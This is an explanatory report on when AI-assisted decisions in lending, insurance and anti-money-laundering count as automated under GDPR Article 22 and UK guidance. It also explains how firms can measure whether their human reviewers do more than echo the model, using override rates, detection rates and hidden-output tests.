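# Human Review of AI-Assisted Decisions in Finance and Insurance: When It Is Required and How to Measure the Work It Takes

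## Where models enter lending, insurance and anti-money-laundering work

Human review of an AI-assisted decision means that a person examines a model's output about a customer and can change the result. Banks and insurers have used statistical models for decades to estimate who will repay a loan or how much a policyholder will claim. More recent systems also draft reports, extract facts from documents and estimate damage from photographs. The output is usually a number, a category or a recommendation, and it has no effect on anyone until an employee or the firm's software acts on it.

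Some model outputs are advisory, which means a person weighs them with other evidence and fairly often departs from them. Others are decisive, which means they settle the outcome in practice, no matter who formally signs. The difference matters most for adverse decisions, which go against the customer, such as a refusal, a denied or reduced claim, or a closed account.

### How widely financial firms use AI

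The newest UK figures come from the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), its fourth survey with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat customers. According to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026), 86% of responding firms were using AI, compared with 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The regulators warned that changes in the respondents and the survey's scope limit the comparison.

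Of the 196 firms that replied, 105 answered detailed questions about agents, which are AI systems that can carry out a series of steps themselves. Of these, 80% had deployed agents. The use was mostly supportive, with 80% using agents for decision support, while 46% had systems that execute actions within predefined rules and 22% had agents that need a person's approval for certain actions. Only 2%, or about two firms, had agents that start and carry out actions with limited human involvement at the time. No more than 9% used agents to approve customer outcomes or planned to in the coming year.

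That last figure excludes decisions automated without an agent, such as when a conventional credit score with a cut-off refuses a loan. For automated decisions of every kind, the usual reference is the previous survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), which drew on 118 firms. They reported some degree of automated decision-making in 55% of their AI uses. The Bank classed 24% of those as semi-autonomous, meaning that the system makes a range of decisions alone but involves a person in critical or ambiguous ones. Fully autonomous decision-making accounted for 2% of all uses. The 2% in the 2026 survey is a share of firms rather than uses, so the match is a coincidence and doesn't show that practice has stayed the same.

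The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), quotes the Bank's 2024 figures in slightly altered form in a draft impact assessment, *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026). It presents the 2% as a share of automated-decision uses, whereas the Bank presented it as a share of all AI uses. The ICO also defines automated decision-making narrowly, as a significant decision without meaningful human involvement, while the Bank's 55% includes systems that do involve people. Anyone who applies the ICO's definition to the 55% will overestimate how often UK financial firms make decisions without meaningful human involvement.

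All these numbers depend on how firms label their own systems, and the ICO observes that many organisations call theirs "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics". Firms can also use AI widely without using it widely in decisions about customers. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Report finds uneven AI adoption in financial services*, which covers a global survey, finds that four in five firms have deployed AI, but that most uses are in back-office functions such as software engineering. In the UK in 2024, firms rated only 16% of their uses as highly material. These highly material uses were most common in general insurance, risk and compliance, and retail banking, the areas that include the three workflows below.

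### From application to offer or refusal

Suppose someone applies online for a £10,000 personal loan (the figures here are invented). The lender's software gathers the application form, a file from a credit reference agency and perhaps recent bank transactions. An automated identity check then returns a match or a mismatch, and a fraud model produces a score. If either looks wrong, a fraud analyst asks for documents. An affordability model estimates how much income remains after essential spending. Finally, a credit model combines the data into a score that corresponds to a probability of default, say 4%.

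The lender's credit-risk team had already chosen the cut-offs that turn scores into decisions. Suppose the software accepts anyone below 3%, refuses anyone above 8% and sends the rest to an underwriter, an employee who judges individual applications. This applicant, at 4%, goes to the underwriter, who reads the payslips, sees that a recent fall in income was due to parental leave, and approves the loan. If the score had been 9%, the software would have refused the same applicant without anyone reading the payslips.

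The referral rate is the share of all cases sent to a person. If 150 of every 1,000 applications fall in the middle band, the rate is 15%. The lender can double or halve it by moving the cut-offs, without changing the model.

The information underwriters see alongside the score also matters. Gradient boosting, which adds up the results of many small decision trees, accounted for 32% of AI uses in the 2024 survey. No one can trace its scores by hand, so firms add explanation tools. The most common, which 72% reported, is feature importance, which the Bank of England describes as a general ranking of the model's inputs. Underwriters can use this ranking to see which inputs usually drive scores, but not which ones drove a particular applicant's score.

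An insurance application follows much the same path, but the model's outputs differ. A motor insurer's model might estimate a 5% chance of a claim in the year and an average claim of £4,000, which gives an expected cost of £200. The insurer then adds expenses and a margin to set the premium. A life insurer's model assigns a risk class. Underwriters handle applications that the rules do not settle, such as those involving a complicated medical history, and may ask for a doctor's report before deciding whether to offer standard terms, charge more, exclude a risk or refuse cover.

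In the United States, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the body of state insurance regulators, has surveyed insurers' use of AI by line of insurance. Baker Tilly's *NAIC survey reveals continued growth of AI* reports that 58% of 161 life insurers used AI, planned to, or planned to explore it. The share was 34% for underwriting and 18% for pricing. Insurers typically used the models for automation in both of these areas, but to assist staff in marketing. "Automation" could mean anything from filling in a form to issuing a policy.

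### From claim to payment or denial

A driver reports a collision and uploads photographs. Software extracts the date, the place and the vehicles involved and compares them with the policy. An image model estimates the repair cost. A fraud model produces a score, and a routing rule uses it to send the claim to fast payment, to an adjuster (the employee who assesses claims) or to a fraud investigator. The adjuster checks what the policy covers, may inspect the car or call a witness, and then decides how much to pay or denies the claim.

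*NAIC Survey*, a summary of an earlier NAIC survey of auto insurers, gives the number of companies using models for nearly all of these steps. Ninety-six companies used claims models as an information source for adjusters, 58 to assign claims, 55 to evaluate images of the loss and 50 to determine settlement amounts. Nine used them to approve claims, and none used them to deny claims. Even without denying a claim, a model can reduce the payout if it sets the settlement too low and an adjuster accepts the figure without examining it.

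Health insurers also lean towards automating approvals. Many US health plans require prior authorisation, which is the insurer's agreement to cover a treatment before the patient has it. The NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results* covers 93 companies, 84% of which applied AI to their operations. One company described a process in which its vendor's software converts faxed records into structured data and picks out the clinical facts. A model trained on requests that clinicians had already reviewed then estimates the probability that the treatment is medically necessary, and the system approves the request if that probability is above a set threshold. Several companies said that a person makes every denial, and one described a model meant either to approve a request or to pass it on for ordinary human review.

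Among companies selling individual major medical cover, 68% were using, planning to use or exploring AI to review prior authorisations for approval, and 12% were doing so for denial. The NAIC summary says that 12% of companies "use" AI for denials, but that figure includes companies that were only planning or exploring it. Similarly, 29 of 76 companies (38%) answered yes when asked about automatic decisions on claims that show no sign of fraud, but only 18 (24%) had a system in production.

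Sending every possible denial to a clinician means that a person reviews the decisions that could harm the customer. It also gives the clinician a hint, because a clinician who receives only requests the model did not approve knows the model's result before opening the file.

### From alert to report or closure

In anti-money-laundering work, the bank's systems start the case, rather than a request from the customer. Suppose a small restaurant in the United States makes eleven cash deposits in three weeks, each slightly below the amount at which the bank must report cash to the authorities. The monitoring system produces an alert, a warning that a transaction or customer may need investigation. In many banks, another model then scores the alert by how closely it resembles past alerts that proved worth pursuing, and this score determines its place in the queue.

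An analyst opens the alert, compares the deposits with what the bank knows about the business, and either closes it with a written reason or escalates it. An investigator then examines a longer run of transactions, linked accounts and public records. A language model may summarise the file and draft the narrative, but a designated officer or committee normally decides whether to file a suspicious activity report (SAR). US financial institutions use SARs to report suspected crime to the authorities. The US Treasury divides the production of a SAR into six stages when it estimates the hours involved. If the evidence is thin, the bank closes the case and records why. The bank may separately decide to close the restaurant's account, an adverse decision that is often the only part of the process the owner sees.

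Many people work on anti-money-laundering cases, more than in consumer lending, but a model can still decide a case without human review. Analysts don't see transactions that trigger no alert, or alerts that the bank's rules close automatically because their scores are so low.

The reviewers may also know little about the tool whose output they check. In 2024, outside suppliers provided 64% of the AI uses in UK firms' risk and compliance functions, and 46% of all firms said they only partly understood the AI they used, largely because of third-party models. DIGIT reports that by 2026, third-party products made up 53% of the systems that firms considered highly material, up from 35%.

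### Three forms of human review

"Human review" can refer to three different arrangements, and the loan applicant who scored 9% fares differently under each.

- **Sign-off** is a named person's approval, required before a decision takes effect. An underwriter would have to approve the refusal before the letter went out, and might find the parental leave in time.
- **Review on request** is review by a person after the decision, when the customer asks for it. The applicant receives the refusal, objects, and an employee looks again. Applicants who do not object get no review.
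- **A sample check** is review of a selected share of decisions to test the system, not to decide each case. An audit team might pull 200 refusals from the past month and discover that the model treats parental leave as job loss. The lender corrects the model, but this applicant may never hear of it.

A rule that requires one of these does not require the others, because each acts at a different time and on different cases. In the UK, the ICO explains that the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a general prohibition on significant, solely automated decisions with a duty to provide safeguards, including the customer's right to obtain human intervention. A lender can honour that right for every applicant who complains without having an underwriter sign any refusals. In the US, a bank whose officer signs every SAR offers the customer no review on request, because the law forbids the bank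 to reveal that it has filed one. A firm with an AI policy may not run sample checks either. Of the firms that completed the full 2026 UK survey, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, but only around half reported periodic system reviews.

The workloads differ as well. Suppose the lender refuses 250 of its 1,000 applicants. Signing off on every refusal requires 250 reviews. Reviewing refusals only on request requires 10 if one refused applicant in 25 asks for a review, and checking a 2% sample of all decisions requires 20.

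### Whether the review catches anything

None of the three forms guarantees meaningful human involvement, which requires a person with the information, competence, time and authority to change the outcome. The legal tests for it vary, but the practical danger everywhere is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. *An eye on AI in financial services*, a summary of a global survey by the law firm Burges Salmon, quotes the finding that as decisions become more automated, "errors become harder to detect".

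Two measures help show whether a reviewer does more than agree with the model. The override rate is the share of reviewed outputs that the reviewer changes. The detection rate is the share of the model's wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects. Suppose 20 of the lender's 250 refusals are wrong, and two underwriters each review all 250 and reverse 15. Both have an override rate of 6%. But if 12 of one underwriter's reversals correct wrong refusals and only three of the other's do, their detection rates are 60% and 15%.

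A lender can easily read the override rate from its case system, but to calculate the detection rate it must know which refusals were wrong, and refused applicants leave no repayment record that would show this. Surveys that ask whether people check AI outputs do not measure how many errors the checks catch. For example, the ICO cites research across UK sectors in which 84% of organisations that had adopted AI said they checked its outputs.

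A firm that uses a model in lending, insurance or anti-money-laundering work has to establish whether each model output determines the decision by itself, whether a person must review it, and how much work the review takes. It has to answer these questions separately for approvals and adverse decisions.

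## When a model's output is advice and when it is the decision

Whether a model's output decides a customer's case is a practical question, and in the European Union it is also a legal one under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data.

### Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22(1) of the GDPR protects people against decisions that rest "solely on automated processing" and have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The processing can include profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone from personal data, for example to predict whether they will repay a loan.

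Article 22(2) allows such decisions when they are necessary for a contract between the person and the firm, when EU or national law authorises them and provides safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Stricter conditions apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as the health records that life and health insurers use.

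A firm could avoid these requirements by showing that its model's output was only advice and that someone else made the decision. A German credit bureau made that argument, but the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which gives binding interpretations of EU law, rejected it.

### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA collects data on consumers in Germany and sells lenders a score that predicts how likely each person is to pay. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* describes the case of a woman who applied to TeamBank for a €5,000 loan in July 2018. SCHUFA sent the bank a score of 85.96%, which the bank classed as "significantly increased to high risk", and the bank refused the loan. Her SCHUFA file contained no record of payment problems.

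She asked SCHUFA to give her the data behind the score and to delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and that its contractual partners made the decisions. Hesse's data protection authority rejected her complaint. She appealed to the Administrative Court of Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

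The answer, in the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), was that it is, where the lender "draws strongly" on the score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with the person. The Court reached this by dividing Article 22(1) into three conditions:

- **There must be a decision.** The Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability that someone will meet their payments.
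- **It must rest solely on automated processing.** SCHUFA's software produced the score by profiling, so this condition was met.
- **It must significantly affect the person.** The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer applies to a bank for a loan, an insufficient score leads to refusal "in almost all cases".

The Court applied the word "solely" to how the score was produced, not to how the bank handled the application. The bank's conduct mattered only for the score's effect on the applicant. The score therefore still falls under Article 22 if an employee looks at the file before refusing but the bank draws strongly on the score. Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, explains that before the ruling, companies understood that a final human step kept Article 22 from applying. Noguera also writes that a bank employee made the final refusal in this case, but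 the judgment mentions no employee, only that a third party refused the loan.

The Court was also concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not owe the applicant the explanation that the GDPR requires for automated decisions. The bank might owe her one, but it generally could not give it because it does not know how SCHUFA calculates the score.

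Boardman and Lölfing, lawyers at Bird & Bird, argue in *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings* that the ruling rests on a "questionable premise". In their experience, credit bureaus typically tell lenders in their contracts not to rely on the score alone. These contracts are weak evidence about practice, because they record what lenders agreed to do, while the Wiesbaden court's finding was about what lenders did. But Boardman and Lölfing are right that the ruling depends on that finding. If a lender gives significant weight to other factors, the score falls outside Article 22.

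*To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) points out that the same credit score can be a decision when one bank uses it and not when another does, yet the credit bureau must inform people about automated decisions before it knows how a lender will use the score.

### What later courts have added

The CJEU did not say how much reliance counts as drawing "strongly", and German courts have disagreed about how to prove it. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes the split. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that lenders who pay for the score let it determine their decisions, and left SCHUFA to prove otherwise. Higher regional courts in Nuremberg and Munich refused to presume this and required specific evidence about the individual decision. One of the Munich rulings, OLG München (2025), held that the claimant must show that a contracting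 party's decision rested exclusively or at least decisively on the score.

The Wiesbaden court gave its own judgment in late 2025. TeamBank had confirmed that it requested a SCHUFA score for every credit application, using a scorecard built specially for the bank. It argued that the score was only one of many factors, including income and existing debts. PPC Land reports that the court found that the bank relied on the score enough for Article 22 to apply, whether or not other factors also affected the outcome. The court allowed an appeal. Its judgment is easier to reconcile with the higher regional courts' rulings than it first appears, because the Wiesbaden court was considering a specific loan and had evidence of how the bank used the score.

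Austrian courts have applied the SCHUFA reasoning within a single organisation, which is closer to the position of a bank that builds its own model. The public employment service, AMS, had a tool that sorted job seekers into three groups by their estimated chances of finding work, and each group received different support. Advisers had the final say over each person's group. In *Ro 2021/04/0010* (2023), the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, Austria's highest administrative court, held that this did not settle whether the tool's output was itself the decision, since the lender in SCHUFA had the final say too. Training advisers to question the tool might show that the grouping did not rest solely on it, but the tool could still be decisive. The lower court therefore had to establish which other factors the advisers considered and how much those factors counted.

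When the case went back, the lower court found that the tool was advisory. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the court reached this finding because advisers interviewed each job seeker first, could correct the tool's values, and worked under monitoring designed to catch routine acceptance. The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations, but the court saw no indications that advisers would do so here. The reasoning quoted from the ruling covers instructions and controls, but does not include any measurement of how often seeing the tool's value changed advisers' conclusions.

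In a further ruling in June, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) limited customers' use of this argument. A mail-order company had requested a man's credit score, and the lower court thought it enough that the score could have influenced whether he was allowed to pay by invoice or instalments. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof held that a court must instead identify a concrete decision about the person and determine whether the score decisively influenced it.

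Once an output counts as a decision, the customer can demand an explanation. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The credit bureau later gave her information that showed very good credit standing, although the profiling had treated her as not creditworthy. The Court held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, in a form she could understand and use to contest the result. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every processing step is enough. The Court assumed that an automated decision had occurred, so the case does not establish how small a contract can be before its refusal stops being significant.

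Under these rulings, a decisive score is still lawful if it fits one of the exceptions in Article 22(2). When PayTechLaw reviewed the case law, the German legislature was working on a provision to authorise credit scores specifically. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR's rules on automated decisions, but the judgments above are based on the existing text.

### Applying a rule or evaluating a person

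The UK now has its own version of these rules in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR. The ICO interprets them in *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), its draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), updated in March 2026. The guidance defines a decision as "a conclusion or outcome, reached after consideration or analysis" that may influence actions taken or engage a person's rights.

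This definition is broad, but the ICO excludes software that only applies a simple rule a person has already set. In its example, a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts, so software that rejects a card is only applying that earlier decision. The ICO contrasts this with a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings, payment behaviour and behavioural signals, and then allows or blocks a lease. That result is a decision because it involves a judgement about the person.

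The UK test is whether a person was meaningfully involved in the decision, and the ICO lists criteria for judging this. The test therefore depends on what the person did, whereas the CJEU considered how much weight the lender gave to the score. Under either approach, a firm needs to know whether its reviewers would have reached the same result without the model.

### Agreement and influence

Firms usually track how often reviewers agree with a model, which is easy to calculate but does not measure the model's influence on their decisions. Suppose a lender's model marks 1,000 applicants for refusal, and reviewers who can see the mark decline 950 of them. Agreement is 95%, and the override rate is 5%. The model may seem to decide nearly every case, but these rates don't show how many of the 950 the reviewers would have declined without seeing the mark.

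Now suppose the lender gives the same reviewers 1,000 comparable applications, also marked for refusal, but hides the mark. The reviewers decline 750. They would therefore have declined most of the applicants they refused in the original group anyway, because the payslips and credit files also supported refusal. Seeing the model's output raised the share declined by 20 percentage points, or about 200 applicants.

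Two other invented lenders show how little the agreement figure reveals. All three have 95% agreement.

| | Declined with output visible | Declined with output hidden | Difference | Share of likely approvals that became refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender A | 95% | 94% | 1 point | 17% |
| Lender B (the example above) | 95% | 75% | 20 points | 80% |
| Lender C | 95% | 30% | 65 points | 93% |

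The last column shows the difference as a share of the applicants whom reviewers would have approved on their own. At Lender B, reviewers would have approved 250 of the 1,000 applicants without seeing the output, but approved only 50 after seeing it. The output therefore changed a fifth of all decisions and four-fifths of those that would otherwise have been approvals.

Neither the CJEU nor the ICO gives a percentage at which a model's output stops being advice and becomes the decision. At Lender B, the rest of the file was enough to refuse about 750 applicants, while the output decided the outcome for about 200. The lender cannot tell which applicants are in which group, so the cautious course is to treat the output as decisive for everyone it marks for refusal. Similarly, the ICO recommends that a firm apply the safeguards to everyone if it can't reliably tell whom a decision affects significantly.

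The distinction also exposes a weakness in the evidence behind the SCHUFA judgment. A lender that "draws strongly" on a score is influenced by it, but the finding that low scores lead to refusal in almost all cases shows only that lenders' decisions agree with the score. Banks that never looked at the score might also have refused most of those applicants because of low income or heavy debts. A lender with results like Lender A's could reasonably argue that it does not draw strongly on the score, though none of the judgments above ruled on evidence of this kind. The closest legal basis for collecting such evidence is the Verwaltungsgerichtshof's instruction to find out which other factors count, and by how much.

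### How to run a hidden-output test

The test is a small randomised experiment on the firm's own reviewers.

1. **Choose the output and the decision.** A lender might test how its own model's refusal mark affects the underwriter's decision. If the file also contains a credit bureau's score, the lender should leave that visible in both groups, or test it separately.
2. **Mix the cases.** Include applications that the model would approve as well as those it would refuse. Otherwise reviewers will work out that every hidden case is a likely refusal.
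3. **Assign cases at random.** Software should allocate each application to the visible or the hidden group before anyone opens it, so that both groups contain the same proportions of easy and hard cases. The same reviewers should work on both groups, with the same documents and the same time limits.
4. **Hide every trace of the output.** Colour codes, reason codes, position in the queue, draft letters and colleagues' notes can all reveal what the model recommended.
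5. **Record the reviewer's decision and reasons before revealing anything.** On live applications, the lender can then show the output and have a second reviewer settle any disagreement before the customer hears the result. The test uses only the decision made while the output was hidden.
6. **Compare the groups.** Among the cases the model marked for refusal, subtract the share declined with the output hidden from the share declined with it visible.

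Small tests produce imprecise estimates. With 400 marked cases in each group, Lender B's 20-point difference would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15 to 25 points. With 50 in each, the interval would be about 7 to 33 points, which is too wide to be very useful. The uncertainty is greater if a few reviewers handle most of the cases, because the result then depends heavily on their personal habits.

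A lender could use closed files instead of live applications, which avoids any risk to customers. But reviewers may take more care, or less, when they know nothing depends on their answer.

Even a well-run test measures only the net change in refusals. If the output turned 230 approvals into refusals and 30 refusals into approvals, the lender would see 200 more refusals. The test also can't identify which applicants' results changed, because no one can observe the same reviewer deciding the same case for the first time both with and without the output.

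The test can also understate a model's influence on experienced reviewers. An underwriter who has seen a model's scores for five years may have learned to imitate them, and will then decline the same applicants with the score hidden. Including some recently hired reviewers who have not used the model would help show whether this has happened.

The test also covers only what happens after a reviewer opens a file, so it leaves out anything the model did earlier, such as choosing which cases reach a reviewer.

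### When reviewers agree because the model is right

A lender might reply that 95% agreement is what a good model should produce. If the model identifies people who can't afford the loan, competent underwriters will refuse them too, and it would be odd to treat an accurate model as more suspect than a poor one.

The reply is correct about agreement, which is why the output is hidden. If reviewers agree with the model because the evidence is clear, they will reach the same result without it, as at Lender A. If agreement falls sharply when the output is hidden, as at Lender C, the evidence in the file was not what persuaded them. The lender may still believe, perhaps correctly, that the model is right in those cases and its underwriters are too lenient, but it is then arguing that a decisive output is accurate, which does not show that the output is advisory.

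Article 22 makes exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and consent, but not for accuracy, and a customer can contest a decision even if it is correct. Accuracy is a good reason to use a model, but it doesn't determine whether the model or a person made the decision.

A small difference also doesn't prove that the model is right. If a credit file wrongly lists another person's unpaid debt, the model may recommend refusal, and an underwriter who reads the same file may refuse the applicant with or without seeing the score. The test would correctly show that the output had little influence, but the refusal would still be a mistake. To find such errors, the lender needs information from outside the file, often from the applicant.

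### Cut-offs, queues, letters, requests and closed alerts

Many outputs are not recommendations that a reviewer accepts or rejects. The best way to tell whether such an output is advice or the decision is to ask what would happen to the customer if no one intervened.

**A fixed score cut-off.** The lender in the previous section refused every applicant with an estimated probability of default above 8%. The model's output is decisive for an applicant at 9%, but it may be advisory for one at 4%, whom the lender sends to an underwriter. Although the lender's credit-risk team chose the 8% figure, the software can't apply it until the model has evaluated the applicant. This makes the cut-off much more like the lettings platform than the list of accepted payment cards. The ICO also names the automatic refusal of an online credit application as a significant effect. A minimum age of 18 is different,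 because the software checks a date of birth and makes no judgement about the person.

Suppose a model ranks 100 loan applications each day by how promising they look. If underwriters finish all 100, the ranking changes only how long applicants wait. If they have time for only 70 and unread applications expire after two weeks, applicants who stay at the bottom are in effect refused because of their rank, although no one records a refusal. A lender can check for this by tracking how many of the lowest-ranked applications a person eventually opens.

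An insurer's software drafts a letter denying a claim and places it in the file for an adjuster to approve. If the adjuster has already decided to deny the claim, the draft only saves typing. If the letter is there when the adjuster opens the file, it is a recommendation. It is also persuasive, because sending it takes one click, while paying the claim means writing something new. The insurer can run the hidden-output test by withholding the letter in a random half of cases until the adjuster has recorded a decision.

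An automated request for more documents can decide a claim, though it is often just an administrative step. Suppose software asks claimants for a repair invoice, pauses each claim until the invoice arrives, and closes the claim if there is no reply after 30 days. If 30 of every 100 claimants never reply, those 30 receive nothing, and the insurer's records show no denials to review. The ICO's definition of a decision is wide enough to include this outcome, especially if a model chose whom to ask because it had flagged them as suspicious. The insurer should count claims that lapse after an automated request alongside its denials, and compare them with similar claims for which the software made no request.

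A bank's model gives a money-laundering alert a low score, and the system closes the alert before anyone sees it. The model's output is the decision here, because it alone determined that no one would investigate. With no reviewer to hide the score from, the bank can check these closures only by sending a sample to analysts and seeing how many they would have pursued. Article 22 is unlikely to apply, because closing an alert normally leaves the customer no worse off. Anti-money-laundering rules determine whether the bank may close alerts this way. Data protection law would matter much more if the system responded to a high score by freezing the customer's account. The ICO gives an automated freeze over suspected fraud as an example of a decision that can be significant.

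## What counts as a real human review

A hidden-output test measures how far a model sways its reviewers, whereas the UK's legal test depends on whether a person was meaningfully involved. If someone was, the firm does not owe the customer the safeguards for automated decisions. The current version of these rules dates from 5 February 2026 (Leiu, 2026, *Automated decision-making*). Firms have a reason to claim that a person took part, so customers' protection depends heavily on what the regulator accepts as meaningful involvement.

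### The ICO's five criteria

In the draft guidance it updated on 31 March 2026, the ICO lists five criteria for meaningful involvement. The lending examples here are invented.

1. The reviewer assesses the decision at a point where the assessment can affect the outcome. An underwriter who reads the file after the refusal letter has gone out does not meet this.
2. The reviewer is able to influence the outcome. An underwriter whose screen offers only a "confirm" button can't.
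3. The reviewer has the discretion and authority to alter the decision. If every reversal needs a manager's consent and managers rarely give it, the underwriter has a say but not much authority.
4. The reviewer has the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. This is demanding for the many firms that only partly understand the AI they use.
5. The reviewer takes into account the relevant data and factors behind the decision. For a loan, that means opening the payslips and the credit file as well as looking at the score.

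The ICO says the list is not exhaustive and expects reviewers to apply it to every decision they make about a person. It also tells firms to record how the reviewer was involved. Time is not on the list, but an underwriter with 30 seconds per file could hardly meet the fifth criterion.

Much of this predates the new law. In *Automated Decision Making*, a 2019 blog post for the ICO, Binns and Gallo wrote that reviewers should not "routinely" apply a system's recommendation and need the authority and competence to go against it. They added that automation bias, or a model the reviewer cannot interpret, could make a complex system solely automated even with a reviewer present. The law firm Slaughter and May sees greater emphasis on the reviewer's capacity as the main change in the 2026 draft.

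### Before the decision takes effect, and in every case

The ICO adds two rules that exclude many common arrangements. The reviewer must be involved before the firm applies the decision to the customer, while it can still be changed. Ad hoc spot checks are not sufficient, because unchecked decisions have no human involvement.

Sign-off is therefore the only one of the three forms of review that can meet the UK test. Review on request comes too late. The ICO gives the example of a bank whose software sets credit card limits from customers' spending and repayment history, with human review only if the customer challenges the result, and concludes that the decision lacks meaningful human involvement. If a lender's staff sign off on refusals but not approvals, only the refusals have human involvement.

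Work done before the decision doesn't count either. The people who design a system are not involved in its later decisions, and neither is an employee who only types in the data. The ICO contrasts these cases with an HR manager who receives an automatic flag about an employee's lateness, reviews the attendance data and decides to issue a warning. The manager's decision has meaningful human involvement even though software prompted it.

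All of this was still a draft in mid-November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and the ICO had scheduled the final version for "Winter 2026". On 30 September the new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions, with the same role and powers, according to DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). The Information Commission's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), published on 13 November, still lists the guidance on automated decisions as "forthcoming".

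Regulations also require the regulator to write a statutory code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* (2026) dates these regulations to 12 May. The draft guidance is not binding, but the Act it interprets is, so a firm whose reviewers fail the five criteria already risks a finding that its decisions are solely automated.

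### The European and Californian tests

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more about a system's design than any single decision. It covers high-risk systems, which include most systems for scoring individuals' credit and those for pricing life and health insurance. Providers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, interpret its output, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or reverse the output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the firm using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

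Article 14 doesn't require a person to look at each loan or policy before the decision takes effect. A lender could give its overseers a working override and a stop button and still let the software refuse applicants by itself, if Article 22 of the GDPR allows it. The duties don't apply to these systems until 2 December 2027, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them.

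The California Privacy Protection Agency's regulations on automated decision-making technology include a test for human involvement. The regulations cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, meaning that a business uses the output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. If any of these is missing, the technology falls under the regulations. Businesses that already use it for significant decisions have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

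California's test will matter less to banks than its wording suggests. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the federal Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, which includes most of what a bank collects from someone applying for a personal loan. It also exempts much of the activity that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. These exemptions depend on the data and how it is used, so a bank must still follow the rules elsewhere, such as when it screens job applicants. The regulations list lending and healthcare decisions as significant, but not insurance decisions.

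| | ICO draft guidance | AI Act, Article 14 | California regulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the person must know | The system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks | Its capacities and limits, how to read its output, and the danger of automation bias | How to interpret and use the output |
| What the person can do | Influence and alter the decision | Disregard, override or reverse the output; stop the system | Make or change the decision |
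| What the person must examine | The relevant data and factors | No list of evidence for each case | The output and other relevant information |
| A person in every decision? | Yes, before it takes effect | No | Yes, or the rules apply |
| Position in December 2026 | Draft | Duties start on 2 December 2027 | Compliance date of 1 January 2027 |

None of the three sets a minimum review time or a share of outputs that reviewers should change. A firm could satisfy most of the wording by giving qualified people the power to say no and then sending them more cases than they could read.

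### Cigna's PxDx denials

*How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023), a ProPublica investigation, reported that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna rejected claims without opening the patients' files. "We literally click and submit," a former company doctor told the reporters. Cigna's PxDx software, short for "procedure-to-diagnosis", had picked out these claims by comparing the code for the test or treatment with the diagnosis and flagging combinations that Cigna does not accept.

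InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* repeats ProPublica's report, which cited company documents, that doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment this way over two months in 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That average is the best-known number in the case, and it implies about 100 hours of doctors' time in total. The doctors signed denials in batches, so the average doesn't mean that they looked at each claim for 1.2 seconds. The former doctor put the time for a batch of 50 at about ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds per denial.

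Cigna disputes the conclusions drawn from the number. In its motion to dismiss, it called the article "misleading and inflammatory" and said the lawsuits were based on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it. It has also said publicly that PxDx is simple sorting software and not AI, that it covers low-cost tests and procedures, and that it runs after treatment, so no patient goes without care because of it.

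These points bear on how much harm PxDx could do, but they don't show that anyone reviewed the claims. A few seconds may be enough to confirm that two codes don't match, but not to discover that a clinic entered the wrong code or that the patient had a good reason for the test that no code records. The ICO's UK guidance doesn't govern an American insurer, but its criteria help locate the problem. Cigna's doctors were qualified and, as far as the reporting shows, had the authority to refuse to sign, but the reported process lacked attention to each patient's data. Any medical judgement that went into the list of accepted codes came at the design stage, and the ICO doesn't count involvement at that stage as human review.

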